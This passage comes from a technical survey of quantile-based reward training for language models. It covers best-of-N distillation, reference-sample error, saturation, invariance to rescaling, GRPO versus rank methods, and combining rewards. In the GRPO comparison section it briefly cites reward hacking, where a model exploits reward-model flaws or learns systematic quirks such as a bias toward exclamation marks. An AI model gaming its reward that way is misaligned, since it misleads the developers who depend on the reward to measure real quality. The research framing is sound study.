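For the same median response, the standard error of the log-quantile is 0.25. Best-of-N multiplies the log-quantile by N − 1, because the optimal policy scales each response's probability by $u^{N-1}$. With N = 8, the target log-probability therefore has a standard error of 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 nats. Best-of-8 should make a median response 16 times less likely, but an error of one standard deviation would change that factor to about 3 or 92.

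Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of their reasons for avoiding large N. Its practical importance depends on which responses the policy produces, and a policy close to best-of-N rarely produces median ones. The average quantile under best-of-N is N/(N+1), where (1−p)/p equals 1/N. The error there is

$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{kN}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}}$$

nats, or 0.62 for N = 8 and k = 16. To hold the error steady, k has to grow in proportion to N, and k = 4N keeps it at about half a nat. The formula is only a guide here, because few of the k samples lie above such a response and the error is far from symmetric.

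### Responses that beat every sample

Near the top of the scale the main problem is saturation, when a response beats all k reference samples. To see how often this happens, pool the N responses that best-of-N draws with the k reference samples. All N + k come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the best of the pool. The best-of-N response beats every reference sample exactly when the overall best is one of the N, so

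$$P(\text{saturation})=\frac{N}{N+k}.$$

The same result follows from the density of the selected response's quantile u. Under best-of-N, this density is $Nu^{N-1}$, which *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) also derives when analyzing the post-training of visual models. A response at quantile u beats all k reference samples with probability $u^k$, and integrating the product of this probability and the density from 0 to 1 gives N/(N+k).

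Once the policy has reached best-of-N, one response in three is saturated for N = 8 and k = 16, and 76% are saturated for N = 100 and k = 32. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, the fraction is only 1/(k+1), so the problem grows as training succeeds.

The policy cannot learn which saturated responses are better, and the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. For example, best-of-100 would multiply the odds of a response at the 99.9th percentile over one at the 97th by about 18. If both responses beat all the reference samples for their prompt, training on those samples does not change those odds.

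This puts a ceiling on what a fixed set of samples can teach. Suppose a policy fits the estimates for every prompt perfectly and the KL penalty is negligible. It then puts all its probability on responses that beat all k samples and spreads it among them as the reference policy would. The best of k samples has an average quantile of k/(k+1), and the policy's responses lie on average halfway between there and 1. Its win rate is therefore

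$$1-\frac{1}{2(k+1)},$$

which is the win rate of best-of-(2k+1). Sixteen samples per prompt can take such a policy as far as best-of-33 in win rate, and two samples as far as best-of-5, whatever N the developer sets.

### Cached and fresh samples

That ceiling assumes the same k samples are used for a prompt throughout training. A developer can generate the samples once and store their scores, or draw new ones each time the prompt comes up. The formulas for a single estimate are the same either way, but the consequences differ.

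With cached samples, the error for each prompt is fixed. If the 16 stored responses happen to be unusually good, every later response to that prompt looks worse than it is, and revisiting the prompt doesn't correct this. But errors on different prompts are independent, and what a language model learns from one request for a summary carries over to the next, so some of the noise averages out. How much depends on how similar the prompts are and how long training lasts. Many passes over a small set give the model more opportunity to fit the errors of individual prompts.

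With fresh samples, the error changes at every visit. The optimal policy depends only on each response's average reward, which for the plain quantile is exactly p, so saturation also disappears from the average. A response at the 99th percentile beats all 16 samples 85% of the time, and one at the 99.9th percentile does so 98% of the time, so the better response earns more over many visits. The difference is small compared with the noise, so the policy learns it slowly.

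More visits don't reduce the logarithm's bias, because it is an error in the average itself. The bias does relatively little harm if the count has the add-one correction. For N = 8 and k = 16, the average corrected log-quantile of a median response is 0.03 too high. Multiplied by 7, this error makes such a response about 24% too likely under the optimal policy, relative to the best responses. At the 10th percentile the bias is 0.31, which makes the response almost nine times too likely, but best-of-8 produces a response from the bottom tenth only once in 100 million attempts. With cached samples, by contrast, a typical error for the median response is a factor of almost six.

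Fresh samples are therefore better in every respect except the compute they require. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) avoids most of that compute in a special case. It trains a model for use with best-of-N and needs the probability that a response outscores a random one from the current policy. Ranking a response within its own small batch was too noisy, since a mediocre response can rank near the top of a poor batch. The method instead keeps the rewards of the 4,000 most recent responses and compares each new response's reward with all of them. To estimate the probability, it adds one to the number of responses outscored, divides by the total plus two, and limits the result to between 0.001 and 0.999.

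Training has already produced and scored those 4,000 responses, so the estimate needs no extra generation. Its standard deviation at the median is 0.008, compared with 0.125 for 16 samples, though the older rewards come from slightly earlier versions of the policy. Reusing these rewards works because the reward in that experiment doesn't depend on a prompt. With an ordinary assistant, a shared store of rewards would mix easy prompts with hard ones, and a response's rank in it would largely reflect which prompt it answered. A learned quantile model is one way to share information between prompts while keeping a separate estimate for each.

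### Experiments that vary the number of samples

Amini and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates on 5,000 prompts, each the first few words of a film review. For each prompt, they estimated the share of reference responses below every possible score, once from k samples and once from 600. They compared the two estimates with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between them at any score and, if it is too large, rejects the hypothesis that both sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test rejected this hypothesis for 6.14% of prompts at k = 5 and for none at k = 250, so they concluded that 250 samples give the same estimate as 600.

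The test cannot support that conclusion. Both sets of samples come from the same model and prompt, so they have the same distribution by construction, and a test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time, however small the sample. With few samples, the test also misses large gaps. At k = 5 it rejects only if the curves differ by about 0.61 somewhere, so the 94% of prompts that passed could still have errors large enough to make a median response look like one of the best.

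The fall in the rejection rate as k rises still needs an explanation, since independent samples would keep it near 5%. Overlap would account for it. If the k samples are part of the 600, the two curves share data and agree more closely than independent ones. The expected rejection rate is then roughly

$$2\exp\!\left(-3.69\,\frac{600+k}{600-k}\right).$$

| Samples k | Prompts rejected | Gap needed for rejection | Rejections expected from overlap |
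|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 0.61 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.02% | 0.31 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.03% |

The match is close enough that overlap probably explains the whole pattern. If so, we can't learn anything about film reviews or reward models from the rejection rates, and the variance formula is a better way to estimate accuracy. For a median response at k = 250, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.03.

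A more informative experiment in the same paper measures the trained model instead of the estimate. Amini and colleagues fixed N at 10, trained with different numbers of reference samples and three random seeds each, and recorded the average reward and the win rate. Both generally rose with k, but 32 samples were competitive with larger numbers. This agrees with the theory. With N = 10 and k = 32, about 24% of responses at the target are saturated, and the error at the average quantile is about half a nat. The experiment used a small GPT-2 model, a sentiment classifier as the reward and a modest N, so it does not show that 32 samples would be enough for best-of-100.

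Matrenok and colleagues varied k on a more realistic task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with QRPO on general chat prompts, using cached reference samples, and measured the reward of its responses to held-out prompts. Performance rose steadily with the number of reference samples when the reference policy had written the training responses, but one to three samples were nearly enough when a stronger model had written them.

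Their explanation is that a stronger model's responses lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where more samples add little precision. The variance formula supports this, since p(1−p) is small when p is near 1. Large quantile gaps between the paired responses in the training set also help. In one preference dataset from the paper, the better response to each prompt had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the worse one about 0.45. A single reference sample then gives the better response a score of 1 about 91% of the time and the worse one about 45% of the time, a difference that is clear over tens of thousands of prompts. Responses from the reference policy have true quantiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so training on them depends on many finer distinctions.

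The number of reference samples needed also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With a beta of 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses overtook training on the stronger model's responses with fairly few reference samples. With a beta of 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all, and the reference policy's own responses needed many reference samples to come close.

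The runs with a small beta are weak evidence of how accurate the optimal policy would be. QRPO divides the estimated quantile by beta when it computes the target for a response, so a small beta magnifies any error in the estimate. For a median response, three samples and a beta of 0.003, the standard deviation of the target is 96 nats. No policy comes near such targets in one pass over the data. In these runs the quantile mainly sets the direction and strength of each update, and a crude estimate is enough for that.

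In online methods, the policy writes its own training responses. At the first step, these are draws from the reference policy, the case in which Matrenok and colleagues found that extra reference samples help. Later the responses move into the upper tail, as with a stronger model's data, but the policy must then distinguish between good responses, and few reference samples have rewards that fall between theirs. It is therefore risky to infer from QRPO's success with one reference sample that one is enough to distil best-of-N online.

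Drawing more samples also doesn't correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. Matrenok and colleagues drew their reference responses at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In early experiments, they combined a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, with a tighter cut-off on unlikely words. The reference rewards varied less, and the trained models performed worse.

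### What the samples cost

The table lists the number of reference samples in each training run. Its last column gives N/(N+k), the share of responses that would be saturated if the policy reached its target exactly.

| Training run | N | k | Saturated at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessa and colleagues, J-BOND | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Sessa and colleagues, news summaries | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Amini and colleagues, film reviews | 10 | 32 | 24% |
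| Amini and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Matrenok and colleagues, Magpie-Air chat | not used | 1 | not applicable |
| Matrenok and colleagues, UltraFeedback chat | not used | 3 | not applicable |
| Matrenok and colleagues, LeetCode programs | not used | 20 | not applicable |
| Apertus | not used | 10 | not applicable |

The film-review row shows the smallest k that Amini and colleagues call competitive. Their fitted curve for the Reddit summaries still gives different rewards to saturated responses. In the QRPO rows, the training responses don't come from the policy as it improves, so the formula does not apply.

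Building a cache takes k generations per prompt and one reward model call per generation. The 98,000 Magpie-Air prompts with k = 1 need 98,000 generations, the 61,135 UltraFeedback prompts with k = 3 need about 183,000, and the 2,641 LeetCode problems with k = 20 need about 53,000. LeetCode needs the fewest generations despite having the most samples per prompt. The extra samples are probably worthwhile, because errors have fewer prompts over which to average out. The choice of three samples seems harder to justify for UltraFeedback, because most methods did best there when trained on the reference policy's own responses, and more samples help in that setting.

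Amini and colleagues report that the run with 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. If that covers all 5,000 prompts, the GPU generated 160,000 short reviews at about 270 a second, and 200 samples per prompt would have taken about an hour. Their model had 124 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 11 hours to generate 32 samples for each of the 5,000 prompts, and about 210 hours for 98,000 prompts. Chat responses are longer than these reviews, so generating them would take more time. The work divides easily among many GPUs, because each response is independent and none of the work requires gradients.

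The share of compute that goes to reference samples depends on how long training lasts. Suppose that generating a response takes one unit of compute and training on a response takes three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A run with 100 cached samples per prompt and 80 passes over its prompts uses 100 units per prompt on the cache and 240 on training, so the cache takes 29% of the compute. With a single pass, it would take 97%. Both figures are probably too low, because a model generates text one token at a time, which is slower than processing a finished response.

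The same accounting suggests why very small values of k can be sensible. With k reference responses, the squared correlation between the estimated and true quantile is k/(k+2), and the number of training responses needed to learn a weak pattern is roughly inversely proportional to that squared correlation. Suppose each training response comes with a new prompt and takes k units of compute for its reference samples, one unit to generate and three to train on. The most efficient choice is then k = 3, and with k = 16 the model learns about half as much from the same compute. This calculation assumes an ample supply of prompts and applies to the plain quantile. It does not carry over to the log-quantile with a large N, where most good responses get the same maximum score if there are only a few reference samples.

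### Changing N and changing the reference policy

Raising N doesn't require more reference samples, because N appears only in the weight on the log-quantile and the sorted list of reference scores for a prompt is the same for every N. Amini and colleagues trained film-review models with eleven values of N from 1 to 512 and three seeds each, and one cache of reference scores can serve all 33 runs. BoNBoN, by contrast, needs more generations per prompt as N grows. Amini and colleagues also found that, with the scores cached, training took no longer than ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO.

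The saving assumes that a fixed k remains good enough as N grows, but accuracy depends on N. At N = 512, even 200 samples per prompt would leave 72% of responses saturated at the target. Setting k = 4N keeps saturation at 20%. The number of reference samples then grows with N, but they are drawn only once per prompt, not once per answer.

A cache loses its value when the reference policy changes. If a policy that has reached best-of-64 becomes the new reference, its responses beat all 16 samples from the old policy 80% of the time, so the old scores barely distinguish between them. Matrenok and colleagues point out the same weakness for any policy that has moved well beyond its reference. They recommend training in several rounds and updating the reference policy between them, which requires a new cache each time. Later rounds can still use the old responses as training data.

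Several rounds may nevertheless need fewer samples in total. Six rounds of best-of-2 lead to best-of-64. Suppose that every round reproduces its target exactly apart from errors in the quantiles. With eight new samples per prompt in each round, or 48 in all, the errors in the log-probability of a response at the average quantile of best-of-64 add up to about 0.38 nats. A single round of best-of-64 would need about 425 samples per prompt for the same accuracy. Six rounds need fewer because each multiplies the log-quantile by 1 instead of 63, and because the later rounds compare the response with samples of similar quality.

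In their experiments on news summaries, Sessa and colleagues updated the reference policy every 1,000 steps and distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 each time. The trade-off between log-quantile and KL divergence was essentially the same as with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16, and the model kept improving after the fixed-N runs had levelled off. Reference samples could still have been cached and reused for the 1,000 steps between updates. J-BOND needs fresh reference samples at every step because its anchor moves each time. With 128 prompts in a batch, each step requires 384 generations, of which 256 are reference samples. Using 16 fresh reference samples per prompt would raise the total to 2,176.

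## What invariance to rescaling the reward gains and loses

Training on quantiles, unlike training on raw scores, requires reference samples, but it makes the reward independent of the units of the reward model's scores. Multiplying every score by ten, taking its exponential, or adding 50 to every score on a single prompt leaves all the quantiles unchanged.

To prove this, let $m$ be any strictly increasing function, and compare a response $y$ with a reference sample $y_i$ for the same prompt. Then

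$$r(y_i)\le r(y)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad m(r(y_i))\le m(r(y)).$$

The estimated quantile is the share of the k reference samples for which the first inequality holds, so replacing every score $r$ with $m(r)$ doesn't change it. The true quantile is the probability of the same event, so it doesn't change either. Each prompt can have its own $m$, because scores are compared only within a prompt. Ties remain ties, so the result holds under all three rules for counting them. Balashankar and colleagues prove it for the rule that gives ties half credit. The result also holds for any k, even k = 2, where the estimate is poor.

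Ordinary code can break the conditions of the proof. Clipping scores at 5 makes all higher scores tie, so it is not strictly increasing. The sigmoid function is strictly increasing, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, it rounds to exactly 1 for any score above about 6.2. The proof also requires applying the same function to the response and its reference samples. In the earlier example with 16 reference scores, a response scoring 0.9 had an estimated quantile of 0.5. If a new version of the reward model adds 1 to every score but the developer keeps the old cached reference scores, the response scores 1.9 and its estimated quantile rises to 0.81.

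The curve that Amini and colleagues fitted to the log-quantiles in their summarisation runs also partly breaks the invariance. If each prompt has its own curve, a shift or a change of units doesn't affect the rewards, because the least-squares parameters adjust to compensate. Other increasing functions do change the rewards. With the curve fitted to the 16 scores, a response scoring 4.1 had a reward of −0.08. An increasing function could double any excess over 3.6, the highest reference score, and leave other scores unchanged. The reference scores, and therefore the curve, would stay the same, but the response would score 4.6 and its reward would become −0.06.

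If three equally likely responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2, training on the raw score with a beta of 1 gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. If the third score is 8 instead of 2, the probabilities become 0.03%, 0.09% and 99.9%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.27 to 1.09 nats. The quantiles are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in both cases, so best-of-2 gives the same probabilities of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, with a KL divergence of 0.16 nats.

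Which behaviour is better depends on whether the 8 reflects real quality. If the third response really is that much better, the policy should concentrate on it, as it does when trained on the raw score, and best-of-2 gives a worse answer 44% of the time. If the 8 is a quirk of the reward model, best-of-2 limits the effect of the error.

### A penalty weight that keeps its meaning

Beta sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so its effect depends on the units of the reward. In the chat experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, the average score from the ArmoRM reward model was 0.152 for the initial Llama model and 0.2005 for the best QRPO model. With a beta of 0.1, training on raw scores would change the relative probability of two responses whose scores differ by that much by a factor of only 1.6. Amini and colleagues give an example where another reward model scores a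 Reddit summary from the reference policy at 3.08 and the best-of-N summary at 9.18. At the same beta, that gap corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁶.

A developer who trains on raw scores has to search for a new beta with each reward model. With the plain quantile as the reward and a beta of 0.1, training raises the probability of a top response by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to that of a median one, whichever reward model is used. Matrenok and colleagues list this as a practical advantage of QRPO, because a beta that works for chat is directly comparable with one for programming. Amini and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards.

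Scores also differ between prompts, and some of these differences are arbitrary. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ at

$$\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the differences between those scores. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, the training data therefore cannot determine that number.

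Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy in ordinary regularised training, but it does matter once a developer applies a non-linear function to the score. Wang and colleagues train on $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a chosen reference response to the same prompt. In their helpfulness experiments, this reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every KL divergence. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw score. Quantiles don't require this correction because the constant cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

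The spread of scores differs between prompts too. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted their 100 scores for each of ten prompts against the ranks, the points for most prompts lay well away from the diagonal on which quantiles would fall. They call the reward model miscalibrated, which seems harsh because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the reference policy's scores to follow any particular distribution. The plot does show that the same difference in score can span many ranks on one prompt and few on another.

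### Near-ties, lost magnitudes and changes of order

Quantiles discard the size of score differences, which, unlike the offset, has a meaning under the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, on any prompt, and a difference of 0.01 means they are almost indifferent.

Invariance to rescaling loses the most on prompts where all responses are nearly equally good. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France, and the reference policy always gives the right answer in slightly different words, so the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Another prompt asks for an essay, and its scores have a standard deviation of 2. The quantiles run from 0 to 1 on both. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.84 nats on each prompt and raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, which is 3.5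 points on the essay and 0.018 points on the capital question.

Training on the raw score raises the average score on a prompt by $s^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. It therefore changes the policy very little on the question about France and much more on the essay. With $\beta = 0.74$, it moves the policy by the same average of 1.84 nats over the two prompts as training on ranks does, but it raises the score by an average of 2.71 points instead of 1.77. If the scores are accurate, ranking them loses about a third of the possible improvement.

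The reward model's small errors on the easy prompt are also systematic, so training can't average them out. The same text always gets the same score, so a slight preference for exclamation marks will recur on thousands of prompts, and the policy can learn it. Quantile rewards give that preference as much weight as the difference between a good essay and a poor one. A developer who has kept the raw reference scores could drop prompts on which they hardly vary, but this gives up some of the invariance because the developer has to choose a minimum spread.

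However, the size of a score is an imperfect guide to value. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a beta of 1, training on the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the responses and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Training on their log-sigmoid reward multiplies the ratio by only 1.01.

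A quantile also doesn't show how good the responses are overall. If all 16 sampled proofs of a theorem are wrong, the least bad one still ranks first. Ordinary regularised training on raw scores is also unaffected by the overall level of quality. The level matters more for methods that imitate the best response, as BoNBoN and J-BOND partly do, because the best of 16 wrong proofs is a bad example to copy. A minimum raw score would exclude that proof, which would pass any minimum rank.

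The log-sigmoid reward does depend on the level of the scores. If two responses score 4 and 3 points below the reference response, their rewards differ by 0.97, but if they score 3 and 4 points above it, their rewards differ by only 0.03. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the responses score below the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response, so the standard doesn't depend on how good the reference policy's usual answers are.

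Rescaling the scores doesn't affect quantile and rank-based rewards, but retraining a reward model can also change the order of responses, and those with nearly equal scores are the most likely to switch. Suppose three equally likely responses score 0, 1.00 and 1.02, and retraining exchanges the last two scores. The exchange raises the probability of the response that first scored 1.00 from 41.9% to 42.7% under raw-score training with a beta of 1, and from 33% to 56% under best-of-2.

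With long responses the change is less abrupt, because many other responses have similar scores, but the same pattern holds. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, raising a response's score from the median by 0.02 moves its quantile by 16 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 2, the quantile moves by 0.4 points. Quantiles are less sensitive than raw scores to a change of units, but more sensitive to small errors on prompts where the scores are close.

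### Comparison with group standardisation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm popular for training models to reason, deals with scale in another way. For each prompt, it draws a group of G responses from the current policy and gives each an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the response's probability:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

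where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ the standard deviation of its scores. Subtracting the mean removes any shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of units. Other increasing functions still alter the advantages. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, remove this dependence by replacing the formula with evenly spaced ranks,

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1},$$

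where $\rho_i$ is 1 for the best response in the group and G for the worst. The table compares the two formulas for groups of three.

| Scores | GRPO advantages | GOPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0, 1, 8 | −0.69, −0.46, 1.15 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |

In the second row, GRPO lowers the probability of the middle response because its score is much closer to the worst than to the best. The ranks don't reflect this difference. The contrast is sharper with four scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 5. GRPO gives about −0.5 to each of the first three and 1.5 to the last, whereas GOPO gives −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. GOPO therefore raises the probability of the third response, which is practically as bad as the worst.

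*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that any error in the reward model's ranking misleads GRPO. Under GRPO, swapping two scores does damage in proportion to the gap between them, so swapping two near-ties in a group with a wide spread does almost nothing. Under GOPO, swapping two neighbours in a group of eight always changes each one's advantage by 0.57.

The last row of the table shows that GRPO also stretches near-ties when the whole group is close together. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in a recommender system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If one item in a group has a single vote out of 40 and the rest have none, it gets the same advantage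 as if all 40 people had named it. One run diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, although a different model with a control on length trained normally. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem. Near-ties are therefore a reason to avoid scaling each prompt separately, but not a reason to prefer GRPO to ranks.

In groups of two responses, standardising the rewards preserves only their order, so it is equivalent to ranking them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that total scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all lead to GRPO advantages of −0.71 and 0.71.

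Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt and GPT-5 as judge. For the largest model, GOPO's win rate against GRPO at the same training step, averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, was 57% on Reddit summaries and 53% on chat. In several settings, GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

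Some of this gain may have nothing to do with ranks. The average squared advantage is 1 for GRPO and

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

for GOPO, or 1.71 for groups of eight. GOPO's advantages are therefore about 1.3 times as large, and with an unchanged beta this has the same effect on the objective as making the KL penalty 1.3 times weaker. Choi and colleagues themselves report that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with advantages scaled to the same size, would separate the two effects. *G3PO* (2026) nevertheless repeats the case for the method, which is that reward models trained on preferences are better at ordering responses than at scoring each one.

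GOPO also ranks responses against each other, while best-of-N distillation ranks them against a reference policy. The average rank within a group stays the same however good the policy becomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that GRPO trains on such rewards even though no policy can raise their average, and that for groups larger than two the update is not the gradient of any objective. Quantile rewards measured against a fixed reference policy do have an objective, and best-of-N is its optimum when the reward is the log-quantile. However, these rewards saturate. Ranking within a group avoids this because the best response always ranks above the second best.

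Balashankar and colleagues compared quantile training with a restricted form of GRPO. They gave both methods 100 samples per prompt, drew GRPO's groups only from the base policy, and trained GRPO for two epochs. The two methods had similar trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Quantile training did better when the user takes the best of four responses, but its reward in such tests includes a transformation designed for that use. The comparison is weak evidence about GRPO as normally used, which draws new groups from the policy as it improves.

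Win rate is also a lenient measure for a method that ignores the size of scores, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. A separate test on helpfulness is more informative because Balashankar and colleagues measured the average raw score from a larger judge model. Their quantile method scored higher at a given KL divergence than the alternatives they tested, including training on the raw reward. Discarding the size of scores therefore did not lower the average, at least on that task.

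### Combining several rewards

Developers often want responses to do well on more than one reward. The simplest approach is to add the rewards, but *Multi-GRPO* (2025) notes that the one with the larger scale or variance then dominates, even if GRPO standardises the sum. Ranking the sum has the same flaw. Ranking each reward before adding can give a different result, as the table shows for three equally likely responses.

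| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum of scores | Quantile of the sum | Sum of the quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 |

C is the best response by the quantile of the sum, although it is the least safe, while B is the best by the sum of the quantiles. Multiplying the safety scores by ten changes the sums to 20, 31 and 18, so C drops from first place to last, but the sum of the quantiles does not change. Ranking each reward before adding preserves the invariance for each reward separately, whereas ranking the sum preserves it only for changes to the total.

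The sum of several quantiles is no longer uniform. With two independent rewards, totals near the middle are more common than extreme ones, so the formulas for best-of-N and for QRPO's constant do not apply. Ranking the totals against those of the reference samples makes them uniform again without generating more samples.

Ranking each reward separately also brings back the problem of near-ties. For example, all responses to a request for a pasta recipe are equally safe, and their safety scores differ only by small errors. But their safety quantiles are spread as widely as their helpfulness quantiles. If the safety ranks are pure noise and both rewards have equal weight, adding the quantiles puts a quarter of response pairs in the wrong order. Adding the raw scores would avoid this if their scales were comparable.

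Adding rewards also lets strength on one property make up for weakness on another, whether the rewards are scores or quantiles. Wang and colleagues give an example in which people prefer one response to a reference response 90% of the time on each of two properties, and prefer a second response to the reference 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the sum favours neither. Adding log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45. With a beta of 1, training on these rewards multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8. If people judge the two properties independently, the product is the probability that a response is good on both.

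Adding log-quantiles has a similar effect. The sum of two log-quantiles is the log of the quantiles' product, and that product is the probability that a response matches or beats one random reference response on the first property and a separately drawn one on the second. A response that ranks near the bottom on either property therefore has a low total, however well it ranks on the other.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and counted a response as a win only if it beat the reference policy's median on both. Adding log-sigmoid rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores. It also did so in best-of-N sampling, which requires no training, for N up to 191. Applying an increasing function to a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, so the improvement must have come from the way the rewards were combined.

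Liu and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding them, which is the counterpart in GRPO of ranking each reward first. If a group has two responses and one fails both of two pass/fail tests, the other gets twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one. Ordinary GRPO gives it the same advantage either way. On AIME mathematics competition problems, their method raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

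One of the paper's illustrations is mistaken, however. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one test and 0, 0, 1 on another, so that every total is 1. The paper states that its method would give non-zero advantages, but the standardised rewards are opposites and cancel if the weights are equal. Quantiles also leave no difference between the responses if ties get half credit, because each response's two quantiles then add up to 1. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that standardising the sum erases all differences between responses with equal totals, and separate standardisation usually preserves some of them. With two equally weighted rewards, separate standardisation preserves none when every response in the group has the same total.

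Rewards with the same spread can still have unequal influence when they are added together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in a sum. If two of three rewards with equal spread have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, each of the first two has 1.9 times the third's covariance with the total. Two reward models that both favour long answers would therefore push a policy towards length almost twice as hard as one, even if a developer converts both rewards to quantiles.

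Changing the weights does not always help. Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes the easiest reward whatever its weight. They had more success when they counted the easier reward only if the score on the harder one reached a fixed threshold. A developer could do the same with quantiles, for example by counting the helpfulness rank only when a response passes a safety test. The threshold should then apply to the raw safety score, because if every reference response to a prompt is unsafe, a response could rank high on safety and still be unacceptable.

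## Choosing a function of the quantile and training on it

The quantile transform $f$ is the increasing function that a developer applies to the quantile before training. Quantiles rank the responses to a prompt, and $f$ determines how much the reward changes with each step in rank. Under the plain quantile reward, all steps count equally, while under the log-quantile reward, a step near the bottom counts more than one near the top.

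### What the transform determines

Regularised training multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by beta, and then rescales. Quantiles of reference responses are uniform, so the quantiles of the optimal policy's responses have the density

$$g(u)=\frac{e^{f(u)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt.$$

The win rate against the reference policy is the average quantile under this density, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log g$:

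$$\text{win rate}=\int_0^1 u\,g(u)\,du,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 f(u)\,g(u)\,du-\log Z.$$

Neither formula contains the prompt, the reference policy or the reward model, so a developer can compare transforms with a few lines of code before training, as Balashankar and colleagues do. The results describe the exact optimum for long responses with continuous scores, and a real training run will fall somewhat short of it.

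For the plain quantile, $f(u)=u$, the integrals have simple answers. With $c=1/\beta$,

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=c\cdot\text{win rate}-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

The logarithm of the quantile with a beta of 1/7 reproduces best-of-8, which has a win rate of 0.889 at 1.20 nats from the reference policy. The plain quantile with the same beta has a win rate of 0.858 at 0.95 nats. If we lower its beta to 0.110, it also reaches 1.20 nats, and its win rate rises to 0.890, slightly above that of best-of-8.

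No other transform can achieve a higher win rate at that KL divergence, because training on the plain quantile maximises the win rate minus beta times the KL divergence. Gui and colleagues prove this and find that best-of-N falls short of the optimal win rate by less than one percentage point, with a gap of 0.9 points at N = 2 and 0.08 at N = 8.

The two policies differ more at the bottom of the scale, where the logarithm is steepest, than they do in win rate. At 1.20 nats, the log-quantile policy gives a response from the bottom half of the reference distribution 0.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the plain-quantile policy. A developer who worries mainly about bad answers might reasonably prefer the logarithm and give up the 0.08 points.

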